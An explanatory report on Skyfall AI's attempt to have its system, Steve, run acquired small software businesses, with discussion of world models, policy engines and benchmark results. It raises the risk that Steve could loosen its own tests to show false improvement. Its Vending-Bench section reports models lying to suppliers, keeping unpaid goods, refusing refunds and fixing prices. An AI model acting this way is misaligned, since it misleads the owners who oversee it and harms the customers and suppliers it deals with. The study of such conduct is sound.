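# Skyfall AI's test of whether AI can run a small business

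## Skyfall AI and the terms of its test

Skyfall AI is a start-up with offices in San Francisco and Toronto that builds AI systems meant to run whole companies. On 20 July 2026, it offered up to $1 million for a small software business, which its AI would manage with very little human help. The goal was to double the business's revenue within six months of the purchase. By 9 November, Skyfall had bought three businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another was still slightly below its revenue at purchase, and the third was too new to assess.

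Many firms already sell AI that does one part of a company's work, such as writing code or answering customers. Skyfall set out to test whether an AI can make all of a small company's operating decisions together, and keep doing so for months.

### The founders and their backers

Skyfall's three founders are Sam Pasupalak (chief executive), Kaheer Suleman (chief technology officer) and Sam's brother, Sumit Pasupalak (chief product officer). Built In SF's company directory entry, *Skyfall AI*, gives 2024 as the founding year.

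Sam Pasupalak and Suleman started an earlier AI company, Maluuba, in 2011, after studying at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). Maluuba worked on software that understands questions in ordinary language. It had partnerships with Samsung, LG and BlackBerry, and built a demonstration that answered questions about a Harry Potter book. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Microsoft bought the company in early 2017 for US$160 million, and *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives the same price. A few months after the sale, a Maluuba team reached the maximum score in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man by splitting the game among more than 150 cooperating programs. Skyfall now similarly divides the running of a company among specialist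 programs.

Press coverage in July often introduced the founders by their Microsoft connection. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026), for instance, called them "former Microsoft AI executives". That description is loose, because two of the three founders led a research lab that Microsoft absorbed, which is much narrower than leading Microsoft's AI business. Sam Pasupalak and Suleman joined Microsoft by selling it their company, Maluuba. Microsoft (2017) announced that Maluuba's engineering and research team would join its Artificial Intelligence and Research organisation, and eeNews Europe's *Microsoft deepens AI assets with Maluuba acquisition* named both men among those moving. Skyfall adds that Maluuba became Microsoft AI in Canada and helped oversee the rollout of AI across millions of devices. Skyfall credits only Sam Pasupalak and Suleman with building Maluuba; Hemmadi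 says the third founder, Sumit Pasupalak, has also launched start-ups.

Skyfall's investors are Fidelity, Inovia Capital, Touring Capital, M13, NextView Ventures and Garage Capital. The company has not disclosed how much they invested. Several of them have publicly praised the test, and they stand to gain if it goes well. Skyfall had 25 staff in July, with most of the research team in Toronto.

### The terms set in July

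Forbes broke the story on 20 July, the same day as Skyfall's own announcement. Much of the later coverage repeats one of these two sources, so agreement between news reports is weak evidence that a detail is correct.

The price limit was $1 million. Skyfall's announcement described the target as a small SaaS business. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use online and usually pay for by subscription. Forbes also included e-commerce companies, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). BetaKit, which interviewed Sam Pasupalak that week, described the target more narrowly as "micro-B2B-SaaS", meaning very small companies that sell software to other businesses and are run by the owner alone or with one to five employees or contractors.

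Skyfall reserved four kinds of work for people:

- signing the documents for the acquisition;
- setting up the initial AI systems;
- creating bank accounts and payment portals;
- filing tax and regulatory documents.

The AI would handle the rest, including pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations.

Initial set-up is the broadest item on that list, because whoever chooses the AI model, writes its instructions and connects it to the company's accounts shapes many of the later decisions. It is also unclear how quickly people were to step back. Gil (2026), citing Forbes, reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that the AI would reduce human involvement gradually, which is a looser commitment than limiting people to a short list of tasks. By November the human role had grown to include an owner who, in Skyfall AI's words, "sets the direction and makes business-critical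 decisions". Neither job was on the July list, so a good result under the November arrangement would support a weaker claim than the one Skyfall set out to test.

Skyfall also promised regular updates and research on the experiment, and PYMNTS reports that the public record was to include any failures. UNLEASH's commentary *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) is sceptical of the idea of an AI chief executive but singles out this promise for praise, arguing that companies selling AI to businesses have spent three years making claims nobody could disprove.

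The success criterion is usefully simple, but it is based on revenue rather than profit. A company could pass by raising its revenue through advertising that costs more than the new customers will ever bring in. The six-month deadline has not arrived and cannot fall before late January 2027, because BetaKit found that Skyfall was still looking for a company to buy in the week of the announcement.

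### What a small software business consists of

A typical business of this kind has one product, perhaps a tool for booking appointments or sending invoices. The program runs on rented servers, and customers use it through a web browser. The business also has a website that explains the product and its prices, a payment service that charges customers' cards each month, an inbox for questions and complaints, and some way of finding new customers, such as advertisements or search results. It has no stock or shop floor, and a manager does nearly all the work on a computer, so it is about as easy a setting for an AI manager as the real economy offers.

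A million dollars buys a fairly small SaaS company. Founderpath, a lender to software companies, cites a median price of 4.0 times the previous year's revenue for SaaS acquisitions in the second quarter of 2026. At that multiple, a company with 200 customers who each pay $100 a month would have annual revenue of $240,000 and sell for $960,000. This is only a rough guide, since individual sale prices can differ widely from the median.

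Churn, the share of paying customers who leave in a given period, is the most important number for such a company. If 10 of the 200 customers cancel in a month, monthly churn is 5%. Each cancellation takes away a payment that would have arrived every month, and a subscription business has to replace that income before it can grow.

Churn makes Skyfall's goal of doubling revenue in six months harder to reach. After losses to churn, revenue has to grow by about 12.2% a month (2^(1/6) ≈ 1.122). Each month's revenue from new customers therefore has to equal about 12.2% of revenue at the start of the month, plus whatever the company loses to churn. With prices unchanged and churn at 5% a month, that comes to about 17.2%. The imaginary company would have to sign up roughly 34 customers in the first month and 61 in the sixth. Over the six months, it would need about 280 new customers to end with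 200 more than it started with, because about 80 would leave.

Price offers another route. Doubling the fee to $200 would meet the goal at a stroke, but only if every customer stayed.

In an ordinary week the manager of this company might decide:

- whether to change the price, offer a discount or add a cheaper plan;
- which advertisements to keep paying for;
- how to answer an angry customer, and whether to give a refund;
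- which software fault to fix first, and which requested feature to leave alone;
- whether a new tool or contractor is worth the money.

Each of these decisions is small, but they affect one another, often after a delay. A price rise brings in more money this month but may lead to cancellations in the next two. In an example that Skyfall uses, a cheap advertising campaign can draw many visitors but few buyers. If those buyers have little use for the product, support requests rise first and churn follows. Sam Pasupalak has described a chief executive's job as making hundreds of decisions a week from thousands of data points. He estimates, according to UNLEASH, that he spends more than half of his own time on operations such as meetings, budgets and campaigns. A company with 200 customers will need fewer decisions, but they will affect one another in the same way.

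### LLMs, agents, harnesses and world models

The best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained mainly on text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, an LLM assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Further training makes the model produce useful answers. On its own, an LLM only produces text, so it can draft a reply to a customer who wants a refund, but it cannot send the reply or return the money.

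An agent is an AI model that can pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, code, a browser or a payment account. In the refund case, the model receives the customer's message and a list of available tools. It writes a request to look up the payment, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model as more text. The model may then request a $30 refund, followed by an email to the customer. The cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

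The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions, division of labour and limits. On a page at Y Combinator, an investor in young start-ups, the start-up Opensteer describes a harness for a single job as a set of files holding a playbook, memory, tools, schedules and approval rules. A harness matters a great deal over six months because an agent without stored memory that opens a new session on Tuesday has no record of the discount it promised on Monday, and without limits, one bad advertising decision could empty the bank account. Two companies can use the same LLM and get very different results because one has the better harness, and when an AI-run business succeeds or fails, it can be hard to tell whether the LLM or the harness was responsible. Skyfall calls Steve, the system it launched in November, an "autonomous business harness".

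A world model is a model that predicts how a situation will change if a given action is taken. In symbols, it is a function f such that

next state = f(current state, action).

For the imaginary company, the current state might be 200 customers paying $100 a month, and the action might be raising the price to $120. The model might predict that the company will have 185 customers three months later, which would raise monthly revenue from $20,000 to $22,200. A manager with a trustworthy model could compare several prices before trying any on real customers. The model can forecast further ahead by using each predicted state as the next starting point, but the errors compound. If each monthly step overestimates revenue by 3%, the forecast is about 19% too high after six months.

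Most public discussion of world models concerns physical space. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) presents them as groundwork for AI that can simulate the physical world, and BetaKit's article likewise explains Skyfall's technology as something like an internal 3D representation. That description fits models for robots, but Skyfall's model concerns customers, product use, revenue and costs.

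Skyfall argues for building a world model because LLMs predict words, while a business needs predictions of consequences. *Beyond the Next Word*, a statement by Skyfall investor NextView Ventures, contrasts business with chess, where the rules are fixed and the board is finite. The effects of a price change are not bounded in this way, since competitors respond and customers adjust. This is a reasonable account of why the problem is difficult, but it does not show that LLMs cannot handle it. An LLM can also write a forecast of what a price rise will do, or write a small program to calculate the effect. Whether a separate world model forecasts any better has to be measured.

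### Why the founders wanted a real company

Skyfall had practised on simulations first. Sam Pasupalak told Forbes that the AI's success in a theme-park game had made the founders confident that it could run a simulated business. He said a real company was the next step, because nobody can build a truly autonomous business without buying one and operating all of it. A partner at Inovia Capital said that Pasupalak cares more about use in the real world than about "static benchmarks", the fixed sets of test problems that researchers usually use to compare AI models.

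There is good reason to prefer a real company, because the designer of a benchmark decides in advance what can happen and what counts as a good answer. In a real company, customers can complain about something nobody foresaw, and a mistake made in September is still there in October. The drawback is that a real company runs only once. Researchers can put ten models through the same simulated year and compare them, but nobody can return Skyfall's companies to the day of purchase and hand them to a human manager instead.

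Buying a company also saves time compared with founding one. Rocketable, another start-up that acquires software products to automate them, says on its Y Combinator page that buying products with existing customers and revenue lets its founder concentrate on the automation. An acquired company's existing revenue also gives Skyfall the baseline it needs for its goal of doubling revenue.

Pasupalak told Forbes that after the first purchase, perhaps in 2027, Skyfall would look at automating businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, and he told BetaKit that the eventual market is "in the trillions". In November, Skyfall announced a smaller next step, which was to acquire five early-stage start-ups for $2 million, or an average of $400,000 each.

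## How Skyfall's system is meant to run a company

Skyfall designed Steve around its founders' belief that LLMs alone cannot run a company, however large they become. In a post on X quoted by Gizmodo, Sam Pasupalak wrote that the market had spent five years on "a single paradigm" of more data, more computing power and bigger models. He thinks the real world is too messy for that to be enough.

### The case against relying on LLMs alone

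In its July announcement, Skyfall AI argued that leading a company takes "recursive simulation", in which each predicted state of the business becomes the starting point for the next forecast. Skyfall says current models struggle with long-running work because they cannot follow how money and people affect one another in a business. According to BetaKit, Pasupalak wants to prove that world models are better than LLMs at long-term planning and at high-stakes decisions under uncertainty.

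The founders also complain that LLMs do not keep learning. Training sets an LLM's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and those weights normally stay the same while people use the model. Morgan Blumberg, a partner at Skyfall's investor M13, credits Pasupalak with recognising that LLMs "would not be continual learners". A human manager who finds in May that discounts attract customers who soon leave will offer fewer discounts in June, but an LLM with fixed weights will repeat the mistake unless something outside the model supplies the lesson.

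This complaint is fair about the model's weights, but it does not rule out LLMs, because a harness can store the lesson and supply it to the model next time. Much of Steve's own learning seems to work this way. On forecasting, Skyfall's announcements include no comparison of an LLM with a world model on the same business. The founders' best-known evidence is a theme-park simulation from late 2025 in which people did several times better than LLM agents, but LLMs have improved a good deal since.

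### One decision from start to finish

Most of what is public about Steve comes from Skyfall's November announcement and from Stanciuc's article, which relied on results the company supplied. The announcement describes the steps of a decision, but it doesn't include the world model's equations or any record of how accurate the forecasts have been. The example below follows those steps, but all its figures are invented.

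Steve starts from the company's records, which would presumably include payments, product use and advertising costs. From these records and other "business inputs", Skyfall AI says, comes a code world model, an executable program that represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs relate. A very simple one would need only three lines:

new customers = visitors × share who buy

customers next month = customers this month × (1 − churn) + new customers

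monthly revenue = customers × price

Suppose the imaginary company with 200 customers paying $100 a month wants to advertise. One campaign pays $0.50 per visitor to reach a broad audience. The other pays $4 per visitor to reach people who already use a similar product. Steve would run the program once for each campaign and compare the results.

| Invented forecast | Cheap campaign | Targeted campaign |
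|---|---|---|
| Advertising cost | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Visitors | 4,000 | 750 |
| Share who buy | 0.2% | 2% |
| New customers | 8 | 15 |
| Advertising cost per new customer | $250 | $200 |
| Monthly churn among them | 15% | 5% |
| Their payments over six months | $3,322 | $7,947 |
| Payments minus advertising cost | $1,322 | $4,947 |

The six-month figures assume that customers pay when they join and then once a month until they leave. If n customers join at price p and a share c of them leaves each month, their first six payments add up to n × p × (1 − (1 − c)^6) / c. The targeted campaign costs more in total and eight times as much per visitor, but the model ranks it higher because more visitors buy and the buyers stay longer.

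Steve would then turn the favoured campaign into a proposal. Skyfall says a proposal can include a forecast, a time frame and a confidence level. Here the forecast might be 15 new customers within 30 days, with 70% confidence of getting at least 12. A confidence level helps the owner only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of forecasts made with 70% confidence come true.

The policy engine checks the proposal before any agent acts on it. If the owner's rules require approval for advertising above $1,000, the campaign waits until the owner agrees. Specialist agents then run the campaign. Skyfall mentions a growth agent, an engineering agent and an orchestrator that coordinates them. The growth agent might place the advertisements while the engineering agent prepares the sign-up page.

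Suppose that after 30 days, 750 people have visited, as forecast, but only six have bought, or 0.8% instead of the expected 2%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because a true rate of 2% would produce six or fewer buyers less than 1% of the time. Eleven buyers would be much harder to interpret, because even if the forecast of 15 were correct, there would be 11 or fewer nearly one time in five. With so few sales, a system that revised its model after every small miss would often be responding to random variation.

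Putting 0.8% into the model cuts the expected gain from repeating the targeted campaign from $4,947 to $179. The cheap campaign now looks better, with an expected gain of $1,322. Its figures are still untested, so a sensible next plan might be to spend a few hundred dollars testing it first.

But the forecast may have missed for some other reason. If the sign-up page failed on mobile phones, the 2% estimate could have been right, and the engineering agent's page testing would need fixing instead. The sales total is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Skyfall says that Steve links each missed forecast to the part of the system that produced it, but does not explain how Steve finds that part. Much of the design depends on this step, because a wrong diagnosis would make the model worse while appearing to correct it.

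### How the policy engine limits Steve

The policy engine can let a proposed action run, let it run and notify the owner, ask the owner for approval, or block it. In Skyfall's example, an owner lets Steve issue refunds of up to $30 automatically and requires approval for anything larger. The owner might also ask to be notified whenever Steve offers a discount, and forbid it to delete customer records.

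The decision has to reach the engine in a structured form, with separate fields for details such as the type of action and the amount. The engine checks the kind of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against an ordered list of rules. The matching rule and any required checks stay attached to the decision, so the owner can later see why, for example, a refund went through.

A limit on single actions does not limit their total. A hundred refunds of $30 cost $3,000, and each would pass the example rule, so an owner would also want a daily or monthly ceiling. Skyfall does not say whether the engine can keep running totals. It says that some rules come from the owner and others were "learnt over time", but does not explain who approves a learned rule before it takes effect.

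The settings also determine how much of the company Steve runs. An owner who asks to approve every purchase and price change is still managing the business, with Steve as a well-prepared assistant. Readers could therefore learn a good deal about Steve's autonomy from the number of approvals per week and how often the owner refuses.

### What Skyfall calls recursive self-improvement

Steve can also change the system that makes the decisions. Skyfall says Steve updates its own code, skills, tests, agent set-up and code world model, and records each change and its effect in later runs. The company gives two examples, both edits to the harness. One is better instructions for customer emails, and the other is a new way to settle a task that two agents kept handing back to each other.

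Retraining an LLM adjusts the model's weights through a long series of small numerical corrections, usually on many specialised chips, and no person can read the result line by line. Editing a harness changes instructions and ordinary programs but leaves the weights as they were. It is quicker and cheaper, and an engineer can read the edit and undo it. The drawback is that the LLM itself reasons no better afterwards, and only has better instructions, tools and checks to work with.

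Skyfall did not say in its November announcement which LLMs Steve uses, or whether it trained any of them. If Skyfall replaced one LLM with a stronger one in October, the businesses might do better in November even if self-improvement had no effect. Separating the two causes would require the dates of any LLM changes, and preferably a test of the old and new harnesses with the same LLM.

In discussions of AI, "recursive self-improvement" usually means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then build even better ones. Skyfall's version is narrower but still has a recursive element, because the results of one change can lead Steve to alter the planning and testing that produce the next.

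The system can edit its own tests, and if it loosens one, more work will pass and the record will show an improvement that never happened. Skyfall says the policy engine governs these changes under the owner's rules. But the engine's listed checks suit refunds better than software edits, because weakening a test costs nothing and affects no customer on the day of the change. An owner would need a rule specifically for such edits and enough technical knowledge to judge them.

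### What is known about code world models

Researchers have studied the method independently of Skyfall, mostly in games. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for LLM agents, describes how the LLM writes a program and running the program produces the prediction. Unlike a forecast made directly by an LLM, this prediction is the same every time for the same inputs, and people can inspect the code that produced it.

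In one of the fullest tests, Google DeepMind researchers gave an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the written rules of a game and records of five matches (Lehrach, Hennes et al., 2025, *Code World Models for General Game Playing*). The LLM wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves and calculated what each would do. The researchers turned the recorded moves into automatic tests and sent failures back to the LLM, which repaired the program until it passed or the budget ran out. A conventional planner then used the finished program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

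This combination beat or equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the ten so that the LLM could not have seen them in training. Gin rummy has a scoring procedure with many steps, and even after 500 calls to the LLM the program predicted only about three-quarters of unseen moves correctly (79% in the paper's text, 75% in its table). The result against Gemini at that game still counted as a success, but in large part because Gemini played poorly.

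The programs also had trouble with hidden information. In a bargaining game, they reconstructed the hidden part of the game correctly in every test when the training records revealed it. When the records did not, accuracy on new examples fell to 67%, although the programs still did fairly well in actual play. Business records usually leave out this kind of information. They show that a customer cancelled, but seldom that a competitor had offered a lower price.

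*Business World Model* (2026) proposes a model much like the one Skyfall describes, covering pricing, adoption, churn, revenue, capacity and cost, but warns that business has no universal laws comparable to those of physics. Another survey, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), points out that software, unlike the social world, has explicit rules, so a machine can check whether a predicted change obeys them. A subscription company depends on both software and social behaviour. A code world model could predict exactly what happens when a card payment fails, but its forecast of how many customers will tolerate a price rise could still be a guess.

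A model that passes all its tests can still lead to bad decisions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a board game with a tie-break rule that decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. A program that modeled the game without this rule passed every test drawn from random play, and more than 98% of its predictions were correct in the positions that mattered for planning. But the player that relied on it won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a player with the full rules.

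The paper gives a formula for the danger:

expected harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N

where r is how often the rule comes up in a random game and N is the number of games tested. At r = 2.5%, a test of 20 games misses the rule about 60% of the time, and a test of 100 games about 8%. More examples did not solve the problem. The LLMs reliably coded the rules they had been told, but did not work out the missing one from examples.

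A software company that has changed its price once in three years is in a similar position. A code world model could match every ordinary month in the company's records and still badly mispredict the effects of a price rise, which is the kind of action an AI told to double revenue would consider.

It is also unclear how much the code adds when the LLM is strong. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, compared agents on 25 public puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where players must discover the rules. All the agents could write and run code, but some had to maintain an executable model of the game while others kept their theory as text. With the LLM GPT-5.5, the text version outscored the plain executable version at both levels of reasoning effort. The best results came from agents that also simplified their executable model and checked that it reproduced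 the results of past moves, though they used substantially more resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the text version completed every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

The games are small, fixed worlds, and Rodionov ran each combination only once per game in the main study. Still, the results suggest that Steve's comparison of forecasts with outcomes may matter more than having a model written in code. That comparison is harder in a business. Replaying a move in a game should give exactly the recorded result, but two identical advertising campaigns will rarely bring the same number of buyers.

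### Other systems called world models

Some press reports confuse Steve's world model with spatial world models, which do quite different work. For example, the start-up Overworld builds video-game scenes that adapt as a character moves through them (Fortune, 2026). Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) defines "world model" broadly enough to cover both kinds.

In October, Skyfall AI also announced a spatial model, SKY-001, which turns text or sketches into steps for computer-aided design software. Despite the similar name, it is a separate product from Steve-001, and its claimed time and cost savings are for engineering drawings.

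The phrase "code world model" has several meanings. Meta's research group FAIR used it for an LLM trained on records of programs running, with the aim of improving its coding. *Code World Model* (2026) uses it for a system in which a coding agent controls a visual world and a video model draws the scenes. Results from these systems give little evidence about whether Steve can forecast churn.

### Morpheus, the training platform

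Skyfall's first product was Morpheus, a platform for reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its simulated warehouses do not reset after each attempt, so a bad decision continues to affect later ones. According to gmagazine's repost of a MarkTechPost summary, the platform also changes demand without warning and inserts failures such as missing data into 5% to 30% of steps, depending on the setting.

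Such a platform is needed. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after deployment, calls the shortage of suitable benchmarks one of the field's main obstacles.

The published results show how difficult that learning is. Skyfall's researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on examples of warehouse work by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared four methods of training it further. No method was consistently best, and all finished far below the theoretical maximum, though that is a somewhat unfair benchmark because it assumes no failures occur. Two of the methods generally adapted to the first set of conditions but failed to adapt when conditions changed again. The researchers evaluated only two of the platform's five environments, both of them warehouse processes, so Blumberg's description of Morpheus as a test of reasoning about "a living business"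 goes well beyond the evidence.

The connection between Morpheus and Steve is uncertain. Skyfall says its researchers use Morpheus to develop the company's models, and NextView Ventures described it in July as the foundation for a planned suite of business agents. The November announcement of Steve does not mention Morpheus. The Morpheus experiments changed a model's weights, whereas Skyfall describes Steve as improving itself by changing the software around the model.

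## Tests in simulated businesses

Sam Pasupalak told Forbes, in remarks Gil quotes, that the theme-park game that gave Skyfall's founders confidence in their AI was RollerCoaster Tycoon, a commercial video game. Skyfall's researchers have also written their own theme-park game, and the results in their paper are much less encouraging. The best AI model scored less than a tenth as much as human players. Pasupalak may have been describing an unpublished system, but the paper, which he co-wrote, includes no AI player that comes close to the human scores.

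Vending-Bench, a rival simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine, gives nearly the opposite impression. Skyfall's researchers accept that LLMs already do better at it than the one person who has tried it.

### Skyfall's theme park

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a park on a 20-by-20 grid, with an entrance, an exit and a path between them. The manager takes one action each morning, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic, changing a price or waiting. Guests then spend the day in the park. They differ in money, energy, hunger, thirst and happiness, and their choices are partly random.

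In a sample record from early in a game, the park has one carousel, a drink shop, a food shop, a janitor and a clown. Thirty guests have spent $213, and after $122 in wages and running costs the park has made $91. The food shop has one portion left, so a larger food order might be sensible. But the manager can take only one action a day, and could instead use the $387 in cash to buy another cheap ride.

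The score is the park's value on the last day, made up of cash, the resale price of the rides and shops, and a small amount for completed research. The easy game lasts 50 days, with everything available from the start. The medium game lasts 100 days and starts with only the most basic rides, shops and staff, so the manager has to pay for research to unlock better ones. A good manager therefore has to work out what the park will need and be able to afford several weeks later.

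The researchers gave six LLMs the game's manual, the current state of the park and a record of the previous five days. Each LLM played three games on each of three maps. The researchers expressed each result as a percentage of a "human ceiling" based on scores from an online leaderboard. On the easy game, for example, GPT-5 averaged $154,456 on one map, or 6.3% of the $2,455,681 ceiling. It reached 12.1% and 8.0% on the other two maps, for an overall average of 8.80%.

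| Model | Easy | Easy after practice | Medium | Medium after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80% | 8.70% | 4.44% | 6.52% |
| Grok 4 | 2.82% | 1.37% | 0.44% | 0.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28% | 0.44% | 1.06% | 0.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82% | 0.63% | 0.52% | 0.42% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.36% | – | 0.27% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29% | 0.10% | 0.44% | 0.09% |

The paper's summary puts human experts ahead by "11.4x" on easy and "15.3x" on medium. Both figures compare the ceiling with the best AI score in each game:

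100 ÷ 8.80 ≈ 11.4

100 ÷ 6.52 ≈ 15.3

The second uses GPT-5's score after practice. Without practice, the medium ratio would be 100 ÷ 4.44, or about 22.5.

These ratios make the difference in day-to-day skill look larger than it is, because a park's profits pay for more rides and early advantages compound. If an AI's park grew each day by a factor 4.7% smaller than an expert's, after 50 days it would be worth only about 9% as much (0.953^50 ≈ 0.09), roughly GPT-5's result on the easy game. For the same reason, a longer game would lower the percentage even if the AI's decisions were no worse. But compounding can't fully explain the medium scores, because on two of the three maps GPT-5 ended with less money than it had on easy, despite having twice as many days, whereas human players ended with more.

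The comparison with people is also uneven. Players on the leaderboard could replay the same maps without limit and share strategies. They typically reached their best scores after five or six complete games, which on medium means 500 or 600 days of experience. The LLMs had at most 100 days of practice, on different maps. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that the human scores are an upper bound and were not achieved under the same conditions. Someone who reads only the headline ratios, however, could assume that the conditions were equal. A fairer test would give people the manual and one attempt, but the paper reports no such score.

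All six LLMs date from 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are poor evidence of what Steve, or any other system built on a late-2026 model, could do in the same park.

### Where the models went wrong

On the medium game, most models spent their research money badly. Models most often researched roller coasters, although the first improved coaster was extremely expensive. Models other than GPT-5 unlocked that coaster in 14 games but never built it in 13 of them. GPT-5 did build it, but in one game it first did so 16 days after the research ended.

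GPT-5 also expanded faster than its staff could manage. Large crowds made the park dirty, which kept guests away the next day. Once the janitors caught up, the crowds returned and the cycle began again. Research into better janitors would have helped, but GPT-5 usually kept building coasters. Grok 4 often spent too much on guest surveys, which cost $500 per guest, twice as much as the cheapest ride.

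Claude and Gemini waited on more than 40% of their turns, compared with 2.65% for GPT-5. Claude in particular tended to conclude that its park could not grow and then did nothing until the end. It also sold new attractions soon after building them, losing a third of their value each time. A lower price or a better position might have fixed the problem.

The models consistently placed buildings poorly. Guests dislike long walks and prefer rides beside water, but the models scattered their buildings, failed to build rides by the water and put identical rides next to each other. GPT-5 sometimes built rides on islands that guests could not reach. The researchers replaced the models' choices of location with a few simple rules, such as building close to the entrance and favouring water for rides. The paper's dollar figures imply that this raised GPT-5's easy score from 8.80% to about 15%, although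 GPT-5 did worse on one map. Three models were also given a picture of the park, and all three scored lower with it.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a small program that chose only what to do and what kind of thing to build, while fixed rules set the location, price and stock. It scored 7.83% on easy, almost as much as GPT-5, and 2.08% on medium, more than every LLM except GPT-5. When the program had to choose all the details itself, its easy score fell to 0.50%. A large part of the gap between GPT-5 and the human players may therefore have little to do with business strategy. But the program trained for up to 100 million simulated days, which no real company could provide.

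Practice did little to improve the LLMs' scores. Before the scored games, five of the LLMs had 100 days in a version of the park where they could undo a day, give themselves money or unlock research, and they wrote notes to use later. Every model's average score then fell or stayed about the same on the easy game, and only GPT-5 and Grok 4 improved on medium. Many notes repeated the manual or recorded details that applied to a single day. Others got causes wrong. For example, Claude noted that adding a food shop had raised the park's rating from about 11 to 46, but the researchers thought a cleaner park was the more likely reason. With longer practice, the gains levelled off and then reversed as redundant and contradictory notes piled up.

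This result matters for Skyfall because Steve, too, is supposed to learn by changing what surrounds the LLM. The notes in this experiment often described whatever followed an action as its effect. Steve could make the same mistake in a real company, where a price change, a new competitor and a holiday can all fall in the same week.

A real company also comes without a manual. GPT-5 scored 2.90% on the easy game without the manual, and practice raised that to 5.95%, making up part of the loss from not having it. On medium, however, practice without the manual cut its score from 3.52% to 0.77%, and the researchers could not work out why.

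Some of the failures came more from the harness than from poor judgement. The models could see only the last five days, which made it hard to follow a plan over several weeks, and Grok 4 sometimes lost track of what it was researching. With practice notes added to its instructions, Claude repeatedly misformatted its answers in six of nine games and eventually decided to wait for the game to end. A better harness could have prevented that without changing the LLM.

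### What a perfect forecast was worth

Skyfall argues that an AI manager needs a world model. The researchers tested this idea in the park with GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest of the LLMs. Each day, GPT-5 Nano tried out five four-day plans inside a world model and took the first action of the plan that ended best. The researchers tried two world models. One was the game itself, so its forecasts followed the true rules. The other, adapted from a method called WALL-E, combined an LLM's predictions with rules learned from practice games.

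| GPT-5 Nano with | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| The learned world model | 0.06% | – |
| The game as a perfect world model | 0.96% | 1.60% |

The perfect model more than tripled both scores, which supports Skyfall's general claim that better forecasts lead to better decisions. The learned model cut the easy score by about four-fifths and raised the cost of a game from $0.13 to $7.22. This failure is not direct evidence against Steve, because Skyfall describes Steve's model as an executable program, while WALL-E relies heavily on an LLM to predict each day. No company will ever have a perfect model, so in practice it matters how good a learned model must be before it helps. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the two models it tested were so far apart in quality.

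On the medium game, GPT-5 with no world model scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 Nano with perfect forecasts of the next four days, at almost the same cost. GPT-5 scored 4.44% at $8.36 a game, and GPT-5 Nano scored 1.60% at $8.09. This raises further doubt about the value of a world model, though four days is a short horizon for a park where research can take weeks to pay off, and a stronger LLM might make better use of the forecasts. The researchers did not test GPT-5 with a world model, which is the combination closest to what Skyfall now sells.

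### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI for safety, released the first Vending-Bench in 2025. Each task was simple, but it was difficult to keep doing them for a very long time. According to Steel.dev's summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order, then go off on a tangent and rarely recover. These breakdowns did not seem to depend on how full the model's memory was.

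In the current, harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

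Andon Labs added problems it had met with its real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms after a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better note-taking and reminder tools than in the first version. The score depends only on the bank balance at the end of the year.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports results for three new models and compares them with earlier ones. The balances below are averages over several runs in which the agent had no competitors.

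| Model | Final balance | Conduct recorded by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | joined or proposed price-fixing in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

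Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3 finished its year with $35, and Grok 4.7 made about three hundred times as much. But newer models do not always do better, and Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. The score leaves out the cost of running the AI, which is small compared with the takings, at $104 a year for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

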